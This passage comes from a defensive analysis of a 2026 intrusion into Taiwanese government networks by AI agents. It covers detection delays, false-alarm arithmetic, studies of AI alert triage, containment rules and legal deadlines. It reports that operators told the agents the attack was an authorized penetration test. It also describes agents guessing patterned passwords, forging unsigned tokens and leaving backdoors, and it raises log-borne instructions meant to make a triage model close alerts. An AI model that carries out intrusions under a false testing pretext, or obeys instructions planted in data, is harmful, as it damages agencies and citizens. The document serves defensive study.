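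In triage, a first-tier analyst either closes each alert or passes it to a more experienced colleague. A closed alert may never get a second look. *CORTEX* (2025), which proposes AI agents for this job, says that monitoring centers often face tens of thousands of alerts a day. It cites research in which nearly 99% of alerts were false, and industry reports that put the share at 40 to 45%. These figures probably differ partly because some sources count accurate but harmless alerts as false and others don't.

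Taiwan also monitors government networks at the national level. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *114年度國家資通安全情勢報告* (2026), which covers 2025, describes a joint system that collects threat information from across government and from security vendors, sorts it into nine types such as scanning, malware and intrusion attempts, and sends warnings back to the agencies. The August 31 alert about idle websites and exposed test systems, which STUST reposted, came through the national center for sharing such information. The alert's serial number ends in 741. If the numbers run in order from January, the center had sent about three alerts of that kind a day, and a busy agency could easily overlook one.

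In 2025, agencies filed 72.89% of their incident reports only after receiving one of these warnings. That figure probably overstates what monitoring catches, because it seems to include drills. The ministry's weekly report for July 7 to 13, 2025 lists successful attacks by the government's own testers, which the government would know about without monitoring, among the incidents that agencies reported after a warning.

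Much of the detection relies on recognizing known threats. The government's email screening examined about 109.6 million messages in 2025 and marked 1.49 million as suspicious. About 98% of the suspicious messages contained a link or attachment that matched a known threat. The other 26,000 or so needed closer analysis, in which software opens the attachment in an isolated environment and records what it does. According to published accounts of Dream's findings, the July agents did not get in by email, so even perfect email screening would have missed them.

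The national system also sees only a small part of what happens on each network. According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *第25次主管會議紀錄* (2026), the minutes of a June managers' meeting, the ministry's IT department alone blocked more than 7 million outside attacks in one month. All government agencies together contributed 73,650 items to joint monitoring in July, about a hundredth as many. Nobody could read millions of reports, so agencies and vendors have to filter what they send. But they can easily discard a few odd logins, which the national system then can't analyze.

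### The gap before the alerts

The ministry has not published the day its monitors first noticed the attack, so the detection delay could be from a few hours to 19 days. A short delay would have quite different causes from a long one. The dates in this table are hypothetical.

| If monitors recognized the attack on | Detection delay | Further wait for an alert | Where the problem would lie |
|---|---|---|---|
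| July 2 | 1 day | 18 days | Analysis and sharing |
| July 10 | 9 days | 10 days | Both |
| July 19 | 18 days | 1 day | Sensors, rules or triage |

More sensors would do little good in the first case, and a faster alert system would do little good in the last.

Detection may have come late, but the evidence is weak. The ministry said it began investigating immediately, according to Focus Taiwan, and Blanchard and Satter report that the alerts from July 20 went out during that investigation. If "immediately" means as soon as the monitors noticed something, and the investigation had only recently begun on July 20, detection probably came closer to July 20 than to July 1. But an investigation into several agencies could also have been running for two weeks by then.

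If the monitors recognized the attack on July 2, they did so with two days of it remaining, yet other agencies heard nothing for 18 days. If they recognized it only on July 19, four days of password guessing and copying had passed without anyone understanding them.

The alerts could still have been useful on July 20. The agents had taken database passwords and left themselves a way back in, so the intrusion may not have been over when the twelfth wave ended. The nuclear safety agency and the energy companies could also have searched their logs for the same addresses and learned which of their weak points the agents had found.

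For each serious incident, a government could publish when the attacker first acted, when a sensor first recorded the activity, when an analyst recognized it and when other agencies received a warning. Taiwan has published only the time of the warning. Outsiders know from Dream when the attacker first acted.

### Why the monthly totals did not reveal the attack

Taiwan's statistics made July look like a quiet month despite the attack. The Ministry of Digital Affairs (數位發展部) counted 16,464 fewer shared items than in June, a fall of 18%, and incident reports fell from 187 to 145. The drop in reports was entirely due to drills, which accounted for 104 reports in June, according to the ministry's bulletin for that month, and 62 in July. Agencies filed 83 other reports in each month.

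| Month | Shared items | Change from the month before | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 92,214 | +2,539 | 235 |
| August 2025 | 89,438 | −2,776 | 158 |
| September 2025 | 65,230 | −24,208 | 106 |
| June 2026 | 90,114 | +2,603 | 187 |
| July 2026 | 73,650 | −16,464 | 145 |

A campaign against a few agencies is too small to show up in numbers that vary this much. The September 2025 bulletin records a bigger fall than July's. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Cybersecurity Monthly Report (August 2024)* (2024) records a rise of 13,938, more than 9,000 of it from extra malware detections. One burst of malware can therefore move the total far more than a careful break-in. Drills also distort the incident reports. Successful drill attacks account for 53% of the reports in the August 2025 bulletin, and the year-on-year comparison for July 2026 starts from an unusually high 235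 reports in the July 2025 bulletin.

The mix of threats barely changed either. Between June and July 2026, information gathering, which includes scanning, fell from 55% to 54% of identifiable threats, and intrusion attempts fell from 23% to 21%. Actual intrusions stayed at 9%. If these percentages apply to all the items, reports of information gathering fell by almost 10,000 in the month when agents were scanning a nuclear regulator and at least seven energy companies.

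Such counts are also a poor measure of attacks like the one in July. A firewall that blocks the same scanner 500 times can easily produce more items than a successful login with a guessed password, which may produce none. And an agency that discovered its losses in August would probably have reported them that month.

The bulletin mentions the AI agents under incident reports, but its analysis of the shared items singles out LxBase RAT, a data-stealing program that hackers were spreading by email. This suggests that the ministry learned about the agents mainly by investigating incidents at particular agencies, and that nothing in the shared items had shown them to be a trend.

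The severity of incidents would be a better guide than their number. Taiwan already grades incidents from 1 to 4 by their effect on confidentiality, accuracy and availability. In 2025, 85.48% were at level 1, 4.66% were at level 3 and none reached level 4. A monthly count of incidents at level 3 or above, excluding drills, would be small enough for one serious incident to stand out.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

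Even good detectors can overwhelm analysts with false alarms, because real intrusions are such a small share of network activity. For illustration, a monitoring system might have to judge 2.63 million events a day, a number borrowed from Taiwan's count of daily attacks on its key infrastructure. The other numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose that 1,000 of the events belong to a real intrusion. A detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It raises 900 true alerts and about 2,629 false ones, so about one alert in four is real. If the intruder causes only 100 events, the detector raises 90 true alerts and 2,630 false ones, and about one in thirty is real. In general:

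share of alerts that are real = true alerts ÷ (true alerts + false alerts)

Ordinary activity causes almost all false alerts, so the number stays near 2,630 a day whether or not there is an intrusion.

| Real events | Share caught | Harmless events flagged | True alerts | False alerts | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% | 0.1% | 900 | 2,629 | 26% |
| 100 | 90% | 0.1% | 90 | 2,630 | 3% |
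| 1,000 | 99% | 0.1% | 990 | 2,629 | 27% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 0.01% | 900 | 263 | 77% |

Cutting false alarms to a tenth greatly increases the share of alerts that are real, but catching more of the real events barely changes it. At ten minutes per alert, the detector in the top row would create 588 hours of work a day and need about 74 analysts on eight-hour shifts, while the one in the bottom row would need about 24.

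The top two rows also show a disadvantage of attacking at machine speed. Eight agents working at once make far more requests in a day than a patient human intruder, and every request could trigger a detector. An attacker who causes 100 events a day is much harder to find than one who causes 1,000, but needs ten times as long to do the same work.

Combining signals helps more than improving any one of them. If a second, unrelated detector were as good as the first, and analysts looked only at events that both flagged, they would get 810 true alerts and about three false ones. The real gain would be smaller because the detectors' errors would overlap. For example, a backup program that connects to every server at midnight could set off both.

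Analysts also don't need to recognize all 900 true alerts. If the system groups them by account, address and time, one correct decision can expose the whole intrusion. Grouping them is much easier when the same system holds all the records.

### Signals that would have helped in July

Checking for known malware and malicious addresses was of little use against these attackers, who mostly used valid logins and ordinary web requests. Tenable recommends watching for suspicious behavior, such as rapid requests to one interface after another, password testing across many accounts with repeated attempts at the CAPTCHA, and scans of several connected systems within minutes of a break-in.

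Password guessing spread across many accounts is easy to detect if the login service counts how many different accounts have failed logins from one address. If agents at one address tried three passwords on each of 2,000 accounts over four hours, a rule that locks an account after five failures would never fire, because no account would have more than three. The count of different accounts would rise by about eight a minute, so a rule with a limit of 20 accounts in ten minutes would fire in under three minutes.

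That rule has weaknesses. A whole office can share one internet address, so employees mistyping their new passwords on the Monday after a forced change might trigger it. Attackers can also spread their guesses over hundreds of addresses. To detect that, the service has to compare its total number of failed logins with a normal day's. Attackers can also slow down, but at one guess an hour, the same 6,000 guesses would take 250 days.

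Another useful signal is a single source contacting many connected systems. An employee might use four or five government systems in a week. If an address contacts 21 in an afternoon, or an account suddenly tries every system that accepts its login, the only obvious innocent explanations are administration and testing. The best place to look for this is the single sign-on service because it handles the logins for all those systems. According to SecureWorld, 84 stolen accounts passed through the service's bridge in July.

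Decoy accounts avoid most of the false-alarm problem. A decoy looks like an employee in the staff directory but belongs to nobody, so it gets almost no innocent logins. In July the agents found an open directory and tested passwords based on employee numbers. If that directory had included a few invented employees, with passwords that followed the same pattern and no access to anything, the agents would probably have tried their accounts. Agencies could also plant an address in a website's code that no ordinary page uses, since only someone reading the code would request it.

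Taiwan already uses decoys of some kind, since the 2025 weekly report lists honeypots, systems that exist only to attract attackers, among the measures on its dashboard. It is less certain how well decoys work against AI agents. An agent that rates its findings before acting might learn to avoid accounts that look too easy to break into, and an attacker who gets in through an interface that requires no login may never touch a decoy account.

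### Why agencies have to combine their records

Each of these signals is weaker when an agency sees only its own records. Suppose an address sends 40 unusual requests to each of ten agencies. Each agency closes the alert because 40 is fewer than it gets from many harmless search engines. Only someone who holds all ten sets of records can see that one source is going through the government agency by agency.

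Joint monitoring is meant to connect incidents across agencies, but it depends on what the agencies pass on. A report of "scanning, low severity" is enough for a monthly total, but an analyst also needs the address, the exact time and the account involved to connect it with a stolen account elsewhere. The same agents scanned government bodies and private firms, including energy companies, so a system that joined only the government's records would have missed part of the campaign.

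Flagging traffic by country is an unreliable way to detect attacks. In 2025 about 40% of the addresses behind attacks on the government network were in Taiwan. Of the foreign addresses, 52% were in the United States, 11% in the Netherlands and 6% in Japan. The ministry calls these addresses stepping stones because attackers rent or take over computers elsewhere and work through them. Blocking traffic from mainland China would do little to stop an attacker who had rented an American server.

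### When an attack looks like a drill

Tenable warned that agent traffic can be mistaken for security testing. The two look alike because professional testers also map a site, read its code, try weak passwords and scan for forgotten interfaces, often with the same free tools. CyberScoop reported that the July operators told their agents the job was an authorized penetration test. A model that accepts that description will tend to work like a tester.

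Telling drills from real attacks is a practical problem in Taiwan because its government tests itself so often. The 2025 drills covered 71 agencies and 3,823 systems that outsiders could reach, and testers found weaknesses at 39 of the agencies. In one June 2026 drill, testers got into a contractor-built website by guessing default passwords that followed a pattern. AI agents also guessed patterned passwords in the July attack, so the drill and the attack could look almost identical in a server log.

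Drills accounted for half of the agencies' incident reports in June and July (166 of 332). An analyst who saw the agents' requests at the beginning of July might therefore reasonably have assumed that another drill was under way, though there is no evidence that anyone did.

A register of authorized tests would settle most of these doubts. Testers would enter their addresses, targets and hours in advance, and monitors would treat anything outside those limits as hostile until someone showed otherwise. The register would have to stay confidential, because an attacker who knew the schedule could strike during a test.

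### How well AI sorts alerts

The June bulletin advises agencies to consider using AI to analyze threat information. Unlike a team of analysts, a model can read every alert, but results in published tests vary widely.

*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested models on 135 alerts from two collections of network traffic. The larger set had 50 real alerts and 50 false ones. Claude 4.5 Sonnet identified all the real alerts and dismissed 46 of the false ones, and GPT-5 did slightly better. GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model, classified 75% of that set correctly and 51.4% of the other, where it dismissed only 14 of 30 false alerts.

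Sonnet's four mistakes would matter more in a real monitoring center, where a far smaller share of alerts are attacks. If 100 of 100,000 alerts were real and the model still flagged 8% of the rest, it would send analysts about 8,000 harmless alerts along with the 100 real ones.

Tsegai and colleagues set a harder task, in which the model had to search for its own evidence. They replayed four days of network records containing a staged attack and gave 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from the attack, to GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. They tried five common ways to organize the model's work. The simplest, a few searches followed by a decision, did best but still missed 40.4% of the attack alerts. The worst missed 70.2%, even though it had the model write and answer questions to check its own conclusion.

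The logs show that the models tended to treat an empty search result as a sign that an alert was harmless. One method dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when all its searches came back empty, compared with 30.3% when at least one found something. An empty result may only mean that the model searched for the wrong thing. Self-checking made matters worse. When one method reviewed its decisions, it corrected 16 but changed 79 from right to wrong.

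The researchers then built AIDA, a system that divides the work among agents. One investigates and commits to a conclusion. Another, which can't see the first agent's reasoning, looks for contradictions and missing evidence. A third decides whether to close the alert or pass it on, and needs stronger evidence to close it. AIDA missed seven of the 225 attack alerts, or 3.1%, and passed on 12 harmless ones. Each alert took 12.7 seconds and cost about $0.11, so 50,000 alerts a day would cost roughly $5,500.

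This is a big improvement, but the test was easier than it looks. Two rules about failed web requests produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A filter that forwarded every alert from those two rules and closed the rest would have beaten AIDA without any AI. That filter would be useless on a real website, where ordinary visitors also cause such errors. AIDA caught only one of the five alerts from the attack's rarer stages, though five are too few to judge by. The researchers had also adjusted AIDA's instructions using 170 other alerts from the same staged attack.

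The division of labor may not explain much of the gain either. On a smaller sample, the investigating agent alone did nearly as well as the full system, and the difference could be due to chance. The choice of model mattered more. Qwen3.5 9B, a small model that an agency could run on its own computers, matched GPT-4.1, while Llama 3.1 8B caught fewer than one attack alert in ten.

In a second staged attack, AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack alerts and raised two false alarms. In the case it missed, an agent searched for a web address that appeared only once in a long scan and found only the original alert, and all three agents agreed to dismiss the alert. An AI system that could search only one agency's logs would run into the same problem with a scan spread across the whole government.

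Attackers may also try to influence the triage model directly. Logs contain text that outsiders write, such as usernames and web requests, so an attacker could include instructions to close the alert. The June bulletin describes a related weakness in a government website's AI assistant, which testers could direct to read system files.

Taiwan's drills offer a good way to measure this. The testers know when they attacked, which systems they touched and which methods they used, so an agency could check how many of the resulting alerts its AI closed by mistake. Analysts could then recheck a random sample of the other closed alerts, since a drill tests only whether the model recognizes attacks that the testers thought to try.

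## How fast incident response has to be

Even if an analyst fully understands an alert, the attacker can keep working until someone ends the attacker's logins and closes the openings.

Tenable argues that traditional response plans assume minutes to hours between an attacker's actions, and that AI agents like the one that repaired its login in 31 seconds take away that time. But a government can't tell from the speed of one step how fast it has to respond. It needs to know how much it loses with each hour of delay, and which delays it can shorten.

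### Where the time goes

Response starts when a defender suspects an intrusion, so its delays come on top of the detection delay.

| Stage | What software can do | What needs a person |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming the alert | Collect related logins and check for scheduled tests | Recognize odd but legitimate work |
| Finding who has authority | Call the officer on duty; apply rules approved earlier | Approve anything the rules don't cover |
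| Containing the intrusion | End sessions, lock accounts, slow requests | Close a public service |
| Warning other agencies | Send addresses and times in a standard format | Decide what to reveal about victims and sources |
| Recovering | Restore copies and reset passwords | Confirm that systems are clean and users are who they say |

Finding the right person can take longer than locking an account. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs (數位發展部) wrote response procedures for agencies before it amended the underlying rules in January 2026. These procedures put the head of an agency's IT or security unit in command of the response to a minor incident, and the agency's chief information security officer in command of the response to a serious one. The agency may not know at first which of them should take command, because three odd logins can look minor until someone discovers that they are part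 of a theft of personnel records.

In a serious incident, the procedures sensibly have staff carry out initial damage control before holding the meeting. They also list ways to isolate a system, from restricting permissions to switching off the machine, but they don't specify which of these an analyst on night duty can order alone.

Nights and weekends matter because agents work through them. The attack ran from Wednesday, July 1, to Saturday, July 4, a period with three working days. At eight office hours a day, most officials would have been off duty for about three quarters of the attack.

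Warnings to other agencies can go out much faster than they did in July. The twelve waves came eight hours apart on average, so a warning sent within a few hours could have reached other agencies before the next wave. Taiwan's rules require each agency to set out how it will notify others affected by an incident, but they set no time limit. The January amendment slightly weakened the rules for critical infrastructure providers, which no longer have to specify when they will notify others, only how, according to the ministry's comparison of the old and new rules (數位發展部).

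Recovery gains the least from haste. Under the procedures, an agency without a backup system should copy the affected storage as evidence, rebuild on clean storage and test the result before reopening. An agency with a backup system should switch the service to it and keep the affected machine for investigators. That switch would have needed care in July because the attackers used backup systems to reach other systems, and an agency in a hurry could have moved a service onto a machine they already controlled.

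### What each hour cost at the Taiwan averages

The attack lasted about 96 hours, and the agents took 85 accounts, or one about every 68 minutes. If they worked at an even pace, the loss depends only on how long the defenders took:

accounts lost = 85 × hours until containment ÷ 96

| Complete containment after | Accounts lost | Full waves finished |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | About 1 | 0 |
| 8 hours | 7 | 1 |
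| 24 hours | 21 | 3 |
| 36 hours | 32 | 4 |
| 72 hours | 64 | 9 |
| 96 hours | 85 | 12 |

This calculation counts hours from the attacker's first action. If an agency takes 24 hours to notice the attack and one hour to contain it, it loses about 22 accounts. Cutting containment to one minute would save less than one account. An agency that detects attacks slowly therefore gains little from very fast containment, at least against an attacker working at this pace.

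The even pace is probably a poor assumption. The agents had to map the systems and find the staff directory before they could guess passwords, so they more likely took the accounts within a short period. If they took all 85 in the first two hours of the second day, containment at hour 24 would have saved every account, but two hours later it would have been too late to save any.

Other attackers have been much faster. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes a financially motivated attacker who used a system of several agents. Even if "thousands" means only 2,000, the attacker compromised an average of more than 330 credentials an hour, or about one every 11 seconds. A one-hour response would have been excellent at the average pace of the Taiwan attack, but this attacker would have compromised hundreds of credentials in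 that time.

The number of compromised accounts is also a poor measure of how much data was stolen. An attacker may be able to copy an entire personnel database through one account with access to it, so an agency that contained the intrusion after losing a single account could still have lost most of the 2,564 records.

The calculation also assumes that containment fully works. In July, that would have required closing the agents' other routes as well as locking the 85 accounts.

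### Containment without waiting for a person

Automatic containment means software takes a protective step as soon as an alert meets conditions people set in advance. The steps differ in what they would have stopped in July and in how much harm they do when the alert is wrong.

| Step | What it would have hindered in July | What it would have missed | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| End sessions and force a new login | Use of sessions already open | Guessed passwords, without a second proof of identity | About a minute per person |
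| Lock an account | Logins through the single sign-on bridge | Interfaces that required no login | No work until staff unlock it |
| Slow requests | Password guessing and scanning | Guesses from many addresses | Delays for busy offices |
| Isolate a system | Open test interfaces and copying of data | Stolen credentials that work elsewhere | Everything on the system stops |

Changing a password doesn't always remove an intruder who is already logged in. In its July bulletin, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs (數位發展部) advises websites to end existing sessions after a password reset and make the user log in normally, with a one-time code. That advice followed a separate incident, but it applies equally to the stolen accounts. It would not have been enough on its own, because one interface accepted login tokens without checking that they were genuine, so an intruder could still have used a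 forged token after the real sessions ended.

Slowing requests can gain defenders a lot of time with little downside. Suppose agents can make 6,000 password guesses from one address in four hours. If the login service allows each address one failed login a minute, the same guesses take 100 hours, slightly longer than the entire July attack. With 25 addresses, the attackers would again need only four hours. Limiting only failed logins also avoids delaying 200 employees who share one office address and all log in at nine in the morning.

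Attackers can exploit automatic account locks. An attacker with a staff directory, which the July agents had, could lock out a whole ministry by entering wrong passwords for every employee. Locking accounts for only a few minutes, or requiring a second proof of identity, makes this attack much less useful.

The evidence that software can decide quickly is stronger than the evidence that it cuts off the right people. Tsegai and colleagues' alert-sorting system, AIDA, took seconds per alert, and Accenture's plan is meant to deliver containment in seconds, but neither figure measures how often employees lose access by mistake.

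AIDA's errors allow a rough estimate of how much work automated response would disrupt. AIDA wrongly forwarded 12 of 1,022 harmless alerts, or 1.2%. If a government received 50,000 harmless alerts a day and its software acted on the same share, it would make about 590 mistakes a day. If each mistake locked an account for half an hour, employees would lose almost 300 hours of work a day. If each one only forced a new login that took a minute, they would lose about ten hours. The real rate could be much higher or lower, because the test replayed a single staged attack and AIDA locked nobody out.

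### A locked account and a closed hospital

A simple rule for when to interrupt a service is:

chance that the attack is real × damage avoided > cost of the interruption

Suppose that locking an ordinary account costs $50 in lost work and would prevent $5,000 in damage if the attack is real. The lock is worth it at any chance above 1%, so software can act on weak evidence. Suppose instead that closing a tax website for a day costs $2 million and would prevent $4 million in damage. Now the chance has to exceed 50%, and somebody should look at the evidence first. (All four amounts are invented.)

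Closing a service also does more harm on some days than on others. A tax office can close its filing site for an hour in a quiet month with few complaints, but closing it for an hour on the last day for returns could affect hundreds of thousands of people.

A hospital is harder still, because closing its systems can delay treatment, and that harm can't sensibly be priced in dollars. Emergency services have the same problem, since callers are no better off if defenders shut down a dispatch system to protect it than if the attacker shuts it down. Acronis' *BOSSAI* describes a single operator who used 12 AI agents against organizations in 11 countries and targeted Taiwan's emergency services.

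Drastic containment is tolerable if the service has another way to run. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Cybersecurity Monthly Report (August 2025)* (2025) describes hackers who broke into industrial control equipment at a government agency and connected it to a botnet, a network of hijacked devices. The agency decided that it didn't need to operate the equipment remotely, took it offline and sent staff to run it by hand. Manual operation costs more, especially at a remote reservoir or substation, but the work continued. The agency could have decided whether it needed remote operation long before the break-in.

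The head of an agency could speed up incident response by approving in advance what software and staff may do. The plan could let software end sessions and lock ordinary accounts for up to 30 minutes, let the duty officer isolate test systems and lock administrators' accounts, and let only a named senior official close public services. It would also name a deputy to decide if that official doesn't answer within ten minutes. At a hospital, doctors would help decide beforehand which systems' work can be done on paper and for how long, so that a security analyst doesn't have to guess during an incident.

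Such a plan also needs to limit how many actions a program can take on its own. Locking 20 accounts in an hour may be an ordinary response to password guessing. A program that has locked 2,000 is probably malfunctioning or being manipulated by an attacker, and it should stop and alert a person.

The plan should cover the sign-on service separately. Closing the bridge would have blocked the 84 stolen accounts that passed through it, but also cut off every employee who used it to reach internal systems. Requiring a second proof of identity for all logins during an alert would be a good compromise, if employees have already set one up.

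### Keeping people in the decision

A supervisor may know things that the logs don't contain, such as that strange traffic is an authorized test or that an employee is logging in from abroad because of a conference. An official who closes a public service also has to answer to the public for it, which a program can't do. And software can repeat one mistake across thousands of accounts before anyone notices.

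Investigators also sometimes wait for a tactical reason, preferring to watch until they know the full extent of the intrusion. Locking one account can warn an intruder, who may then switch to a hidden route that the defenders haven't found, such as the one the July agents left themselves. But watching allows more damage when the intruder works without stopping. At the Taiwan averages, defenders who watched from 5:30 p.m. to 8:30 a.m. would lose about 13 accounts, and possibly a complete database.

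Waiting to shut down a system is also a decision, though agencies rarely treat it as one. An official who wrongly closes a tax site will get complaints within minutes, while one who waits too long may never learn which records attackers took during the delay. Officials therefore have a reason to hesitate even when a shutdown would do less harm. Agencies could reduce this bias by recording who chose to wait, when and why, just as they would for a shutdown.

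People can make decisions quickly. In the 2025 Claude Code campaign, the attackers' human operators sometimes approved the next step within ten minutes. At the average rate in the Taiwan attack, a defender who took ten minutes would lose about 0.15 accounts. Most of the loss occurs in the hours before a person with authority looks at the alert, so a duty officer who could act at night would have been more useful in July than software that acts in seconds.

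An attacker taking 330 credentials an hour gets 55 during a ten-minute human review. At that speed, it makes more sense for software to end sessions or lock accounts immediately and for a person to check afterward, because staff can undo a mistaken lock but not the theft of a file. This argument doesn't extend to shutting down a hospital's systems, which could delay surgery, and staff can't undo that delay either.

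### What the legal deadlines measure

Most government rules for cyber incidents set deadlines for reporting an incident but not for containing it. They limit how long an agency can keep the incident to itself, but not how long the intruder can keep working.

| Rules | First report | Containment |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, serious incidents | 1 hour | 36 hours |
| Taiwan, other incidents | 1 hour | 72 hours |
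| EU, NIS2 directive | 24 hours | No fixed deadline |
| US, federal civilian agencies | 1 hour | None in the notification guidelines |
| US, critical infrastructure (not yet in force) | 72 hours | None |

Taiwan's rules are the strictest of these. Under the version the Ministry of Digital Affairs issued on January 5, 2026, an agency has to report an incident within an hour of becoming aware of it. Its supervising body then has two hours to review the grade of a serious incident, or eight hours for a lesser one. The agency has to complete "damage control or recovery" within 36 or 72 hours and deliver an investigation report within a month after that. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, describes the same limits for the critical infrastructure providers and other organizations outside government that the law covers. It says their regulator "shall respond" within two to eight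 hours, but under the rules this response is a review of the incident's grade and may bring no practical help.

The containment limits are still long for an attack like the one in July. The clock starts when the agency becomes aware of the incident. If the attack had been classed as a lesser incident, an agency that noticed it 24 hours after it began would have had until hour 96 to contain it. All 12 waves were over by then, so the agency could have met the deadline without stopping any of them.

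The January amendment may also have lengthened the limit for stolen personal data. Previously, even a minor leak of sensitive information, including personal data, counted as serious and had a 36-hour limit. The ministry removed that criterion, and the grade now depends largely on whether the information belongs to an agency's core business. An agency that considers its personnel records non-core could grade their theft as a lesser incident and take 72 hours. The database passwords and network details that the agents took might justify a higher grade, but the July bulletin doesn't include a grade.

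Outsiders can't check whether the agencies met these limits in July. Under the older response procedures, agencies send their final reports on serious incidents to the ministry as classified documents. Even the first report may not show how long detection took, because an agency only has to say when the incident occurred or when it became aware of it, not both.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), known as NIS2, sets deadlines for reporting significant incidents. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, summarizes them as an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report after a month. Where applicable, the early warning has to say only whether the incident may be malicious and whether it could affect other countries. The authority should reply within 24 hours where possible, according to *Chapter IV*, a copy of the directive's articles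 published by the law firm Hannes Snellman. An organization could therefore warn the authority a day after discovering an attack and wait another day for the reply without either of them missing a deadline. At the Taiwan averages, it would lose 42 accounts in those two days.

American federal agencies report much sooner. The *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) took effect in 2017 and require civilian agencies to notify CISA within an hour of identifying an incident. CISA replies within another hour with a tracking number and a risk rating. Agencies can send estimates and investigate the cause later, so the first report needn't keep staff from containment for long. They can also submit it in a machine-readable format. Agencies must notify Congress of major incidents within seven days, so a four-day attack could end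 three days before Congress hears about it.

Private operators of American critical infrastructure will have more time. A pending rule would require them to report substantial incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). Congress passed the underlying law in 2022. CISA has since sent the final rule to the White House budget office, according to *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, reports that the review was still pending on November 10. Federal contractors that handle sensitive information will also have 72 hours to report breaches under rules that were close to completion in October, according to Starks (2026), in *Major rules for federal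 contractors handling sensitive data*.

A 72-hour report could arrive after nine of the 12 waves in a four-day attack, so it would do little to stop the attack, though it can still help other organizations defend themselves later.

A shorter containment deadline wouldn't necessarily be better. If the law required complete containment within an hour, agencies might shut down services unnecessarily or delay admitting they knew about an incident. A more realistic rule would set a short limit for first steps, such as ending suspicious sessions within 15 minutes of confirming an alert, and keep the 36-hour limit for finding and closing every route.

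### Guidance and drills in 2026

Governments have begun to issue guidance on AI agents, but little of it covers how quickly to respond when agents attack. Blanchard and Satter report that after the July attack, Taiwan's government established protective guidelines and strengthened monitoring so that agencies could block such attacks early, but they mention no time limits.

Taiwan's Administration for Cyber Security published a response guide for companies on July 31, while the government was still issuing alerts about the attack. According to the July bulletin, the guide gives employees without technical training standard steps for six situations, including stolen accounts, infected devices and ransomware. An attack by AI agents isn't one of the six, but the steps for a stolen account should apply whether a person or an agent stole it. The guide probably helps most with incidents smaller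 than the July attack, which involved dozens of accounts and several connected systems at once.

In May, CISA and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. According to Tenable, it warns of agents that gain excessive privileges, behave in unintended ways or leave nobody accountable. These warnings apply directly to automatic containment, because an agent needs extensive privileges to lock accounts and isolate systems. In a survey by the data security company Kiteworks, which Tenable also cites, 60% of organizations couldn't quickly terminate a misbehaving agent. Those organizations should gain that ability before they let an agent contain attacks automatically.

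Taiwan's January rules require a reporting and response drill every year and a test of employees against deceptive messages every six months. They don't require the drill to happen at night or to use AI agents as the attacker. An agency could do both without waiting for new rules by starting an unannounced exercise on a Friday evening and letting agents guess the passwords of test accounts. It could time how long it takes for someone with authority to answer, for the agents' last session to end, and for a neighboring agency to receive a usable warning.

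## Fixing weaknesses before attackers reach them

An agency that responds quickly still has to clean up after a break-in. The Taiwanese agencies could have closed every opening Dream described beforehand, using measures that security teams have known about for years. It is less clear how much each measure would have helped in July, because the agents had several routes to the same data.

### Which measures would have stopped which stage

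| Measure | What it would have stopped in July | What it would have left open | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second proof of identity at the sign-on bridge | Nearly all the stolen accounts | Forged tokens; interfaces with no login | Strong |
| Rejecting unsigned login tokens | Forged logins | Guessed passwords | Strong, but no count of records lost this way |
| Closing the staff directory | Easy collection of account names | Names from other sources | Strong for that step, weak for the whole attack |
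| Limiting password attempts | Repeated guesses | One good guess per account | Weak |
| Separating connected systems | Movement from one server to another | Valid logins through the shared service | Weak |
| Taking backup and test systems off the internet | Their use as stepping stones | The main portal | Moderate |

These ratings are inferences from published accounts of the attack. Measuring the effects would require comparing many similar agencies with and without each measure.

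The evidence is strongest for the second login check. Even a simple code sent to the employee's phone would probably have stopped the 84 accounts that crossed the bridge. A fake login page can trick an employee into typing in such a code, but the July agents guessed passwords instead of tricking employees.

That check would not have stopped forged tokens. Each login token has a field for the signing method, and some badly configured systems accept unsigned tokens with that field set to "none". An attacker can then write a token in any employee's name. TechRadar's *World first autonomous end to end AI attack against Taiwan* treats the unsigned tokens and the password-only bridge as two independent failures, so fixing one would not fix the other.

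The value of one repair depends on the others. Suppose three routes lead to a personnel database. If an agency closes two, an attacker who finds the third can still take every record. Closing the third may then seem to protect the database by itself, but it works only because the other two are already closed. This is a reason to be careful with claims that any single measure would have prevented the July theft.

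Limits on password attempts would probably have done little here, because an attacker who knows an employee's number and how the agency derives passwords from it needs only one guess per account. Banning passwords derived from employee numbers would have worked much better. An agency could have tested its own accounts for them in an afternoon.

Closing the staff directory would have slowed the guessing, but ministries often publish officials' names, and sequential employee numbers are easy to guess.

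Network separation uses firewalls to stop, for example, a test server from contacting a personnel database. It would have done less against the stolen accounts, because single sign-on is designed to let employees reach systems on other networks. Limiting each account's access might have helped more, since few employees need to export a whole staff database. No public report describes the permissions the 85 accounts had.

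The case for securing backup and test systems comes from the ministry, so it is partly independent of Dream. But in Focus Taiwan's translation, the ministry describes what AI agents *can* do with such systems. This may be a general warning, which would be weaker evidence than a finding about what happened in July.

One defense reportedly worked. TechRadar points out that Dream's summary says the attackers installed backdoors, but Dream's detailed account says a login requirement blocked the web shell, a hidden program for controlling a web server. If the detailed account is right, an ordinary login check denied the attackers one way back in, and press reports that they gained lasting access are at least partly wrong.

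### Why governments leave such openings in place

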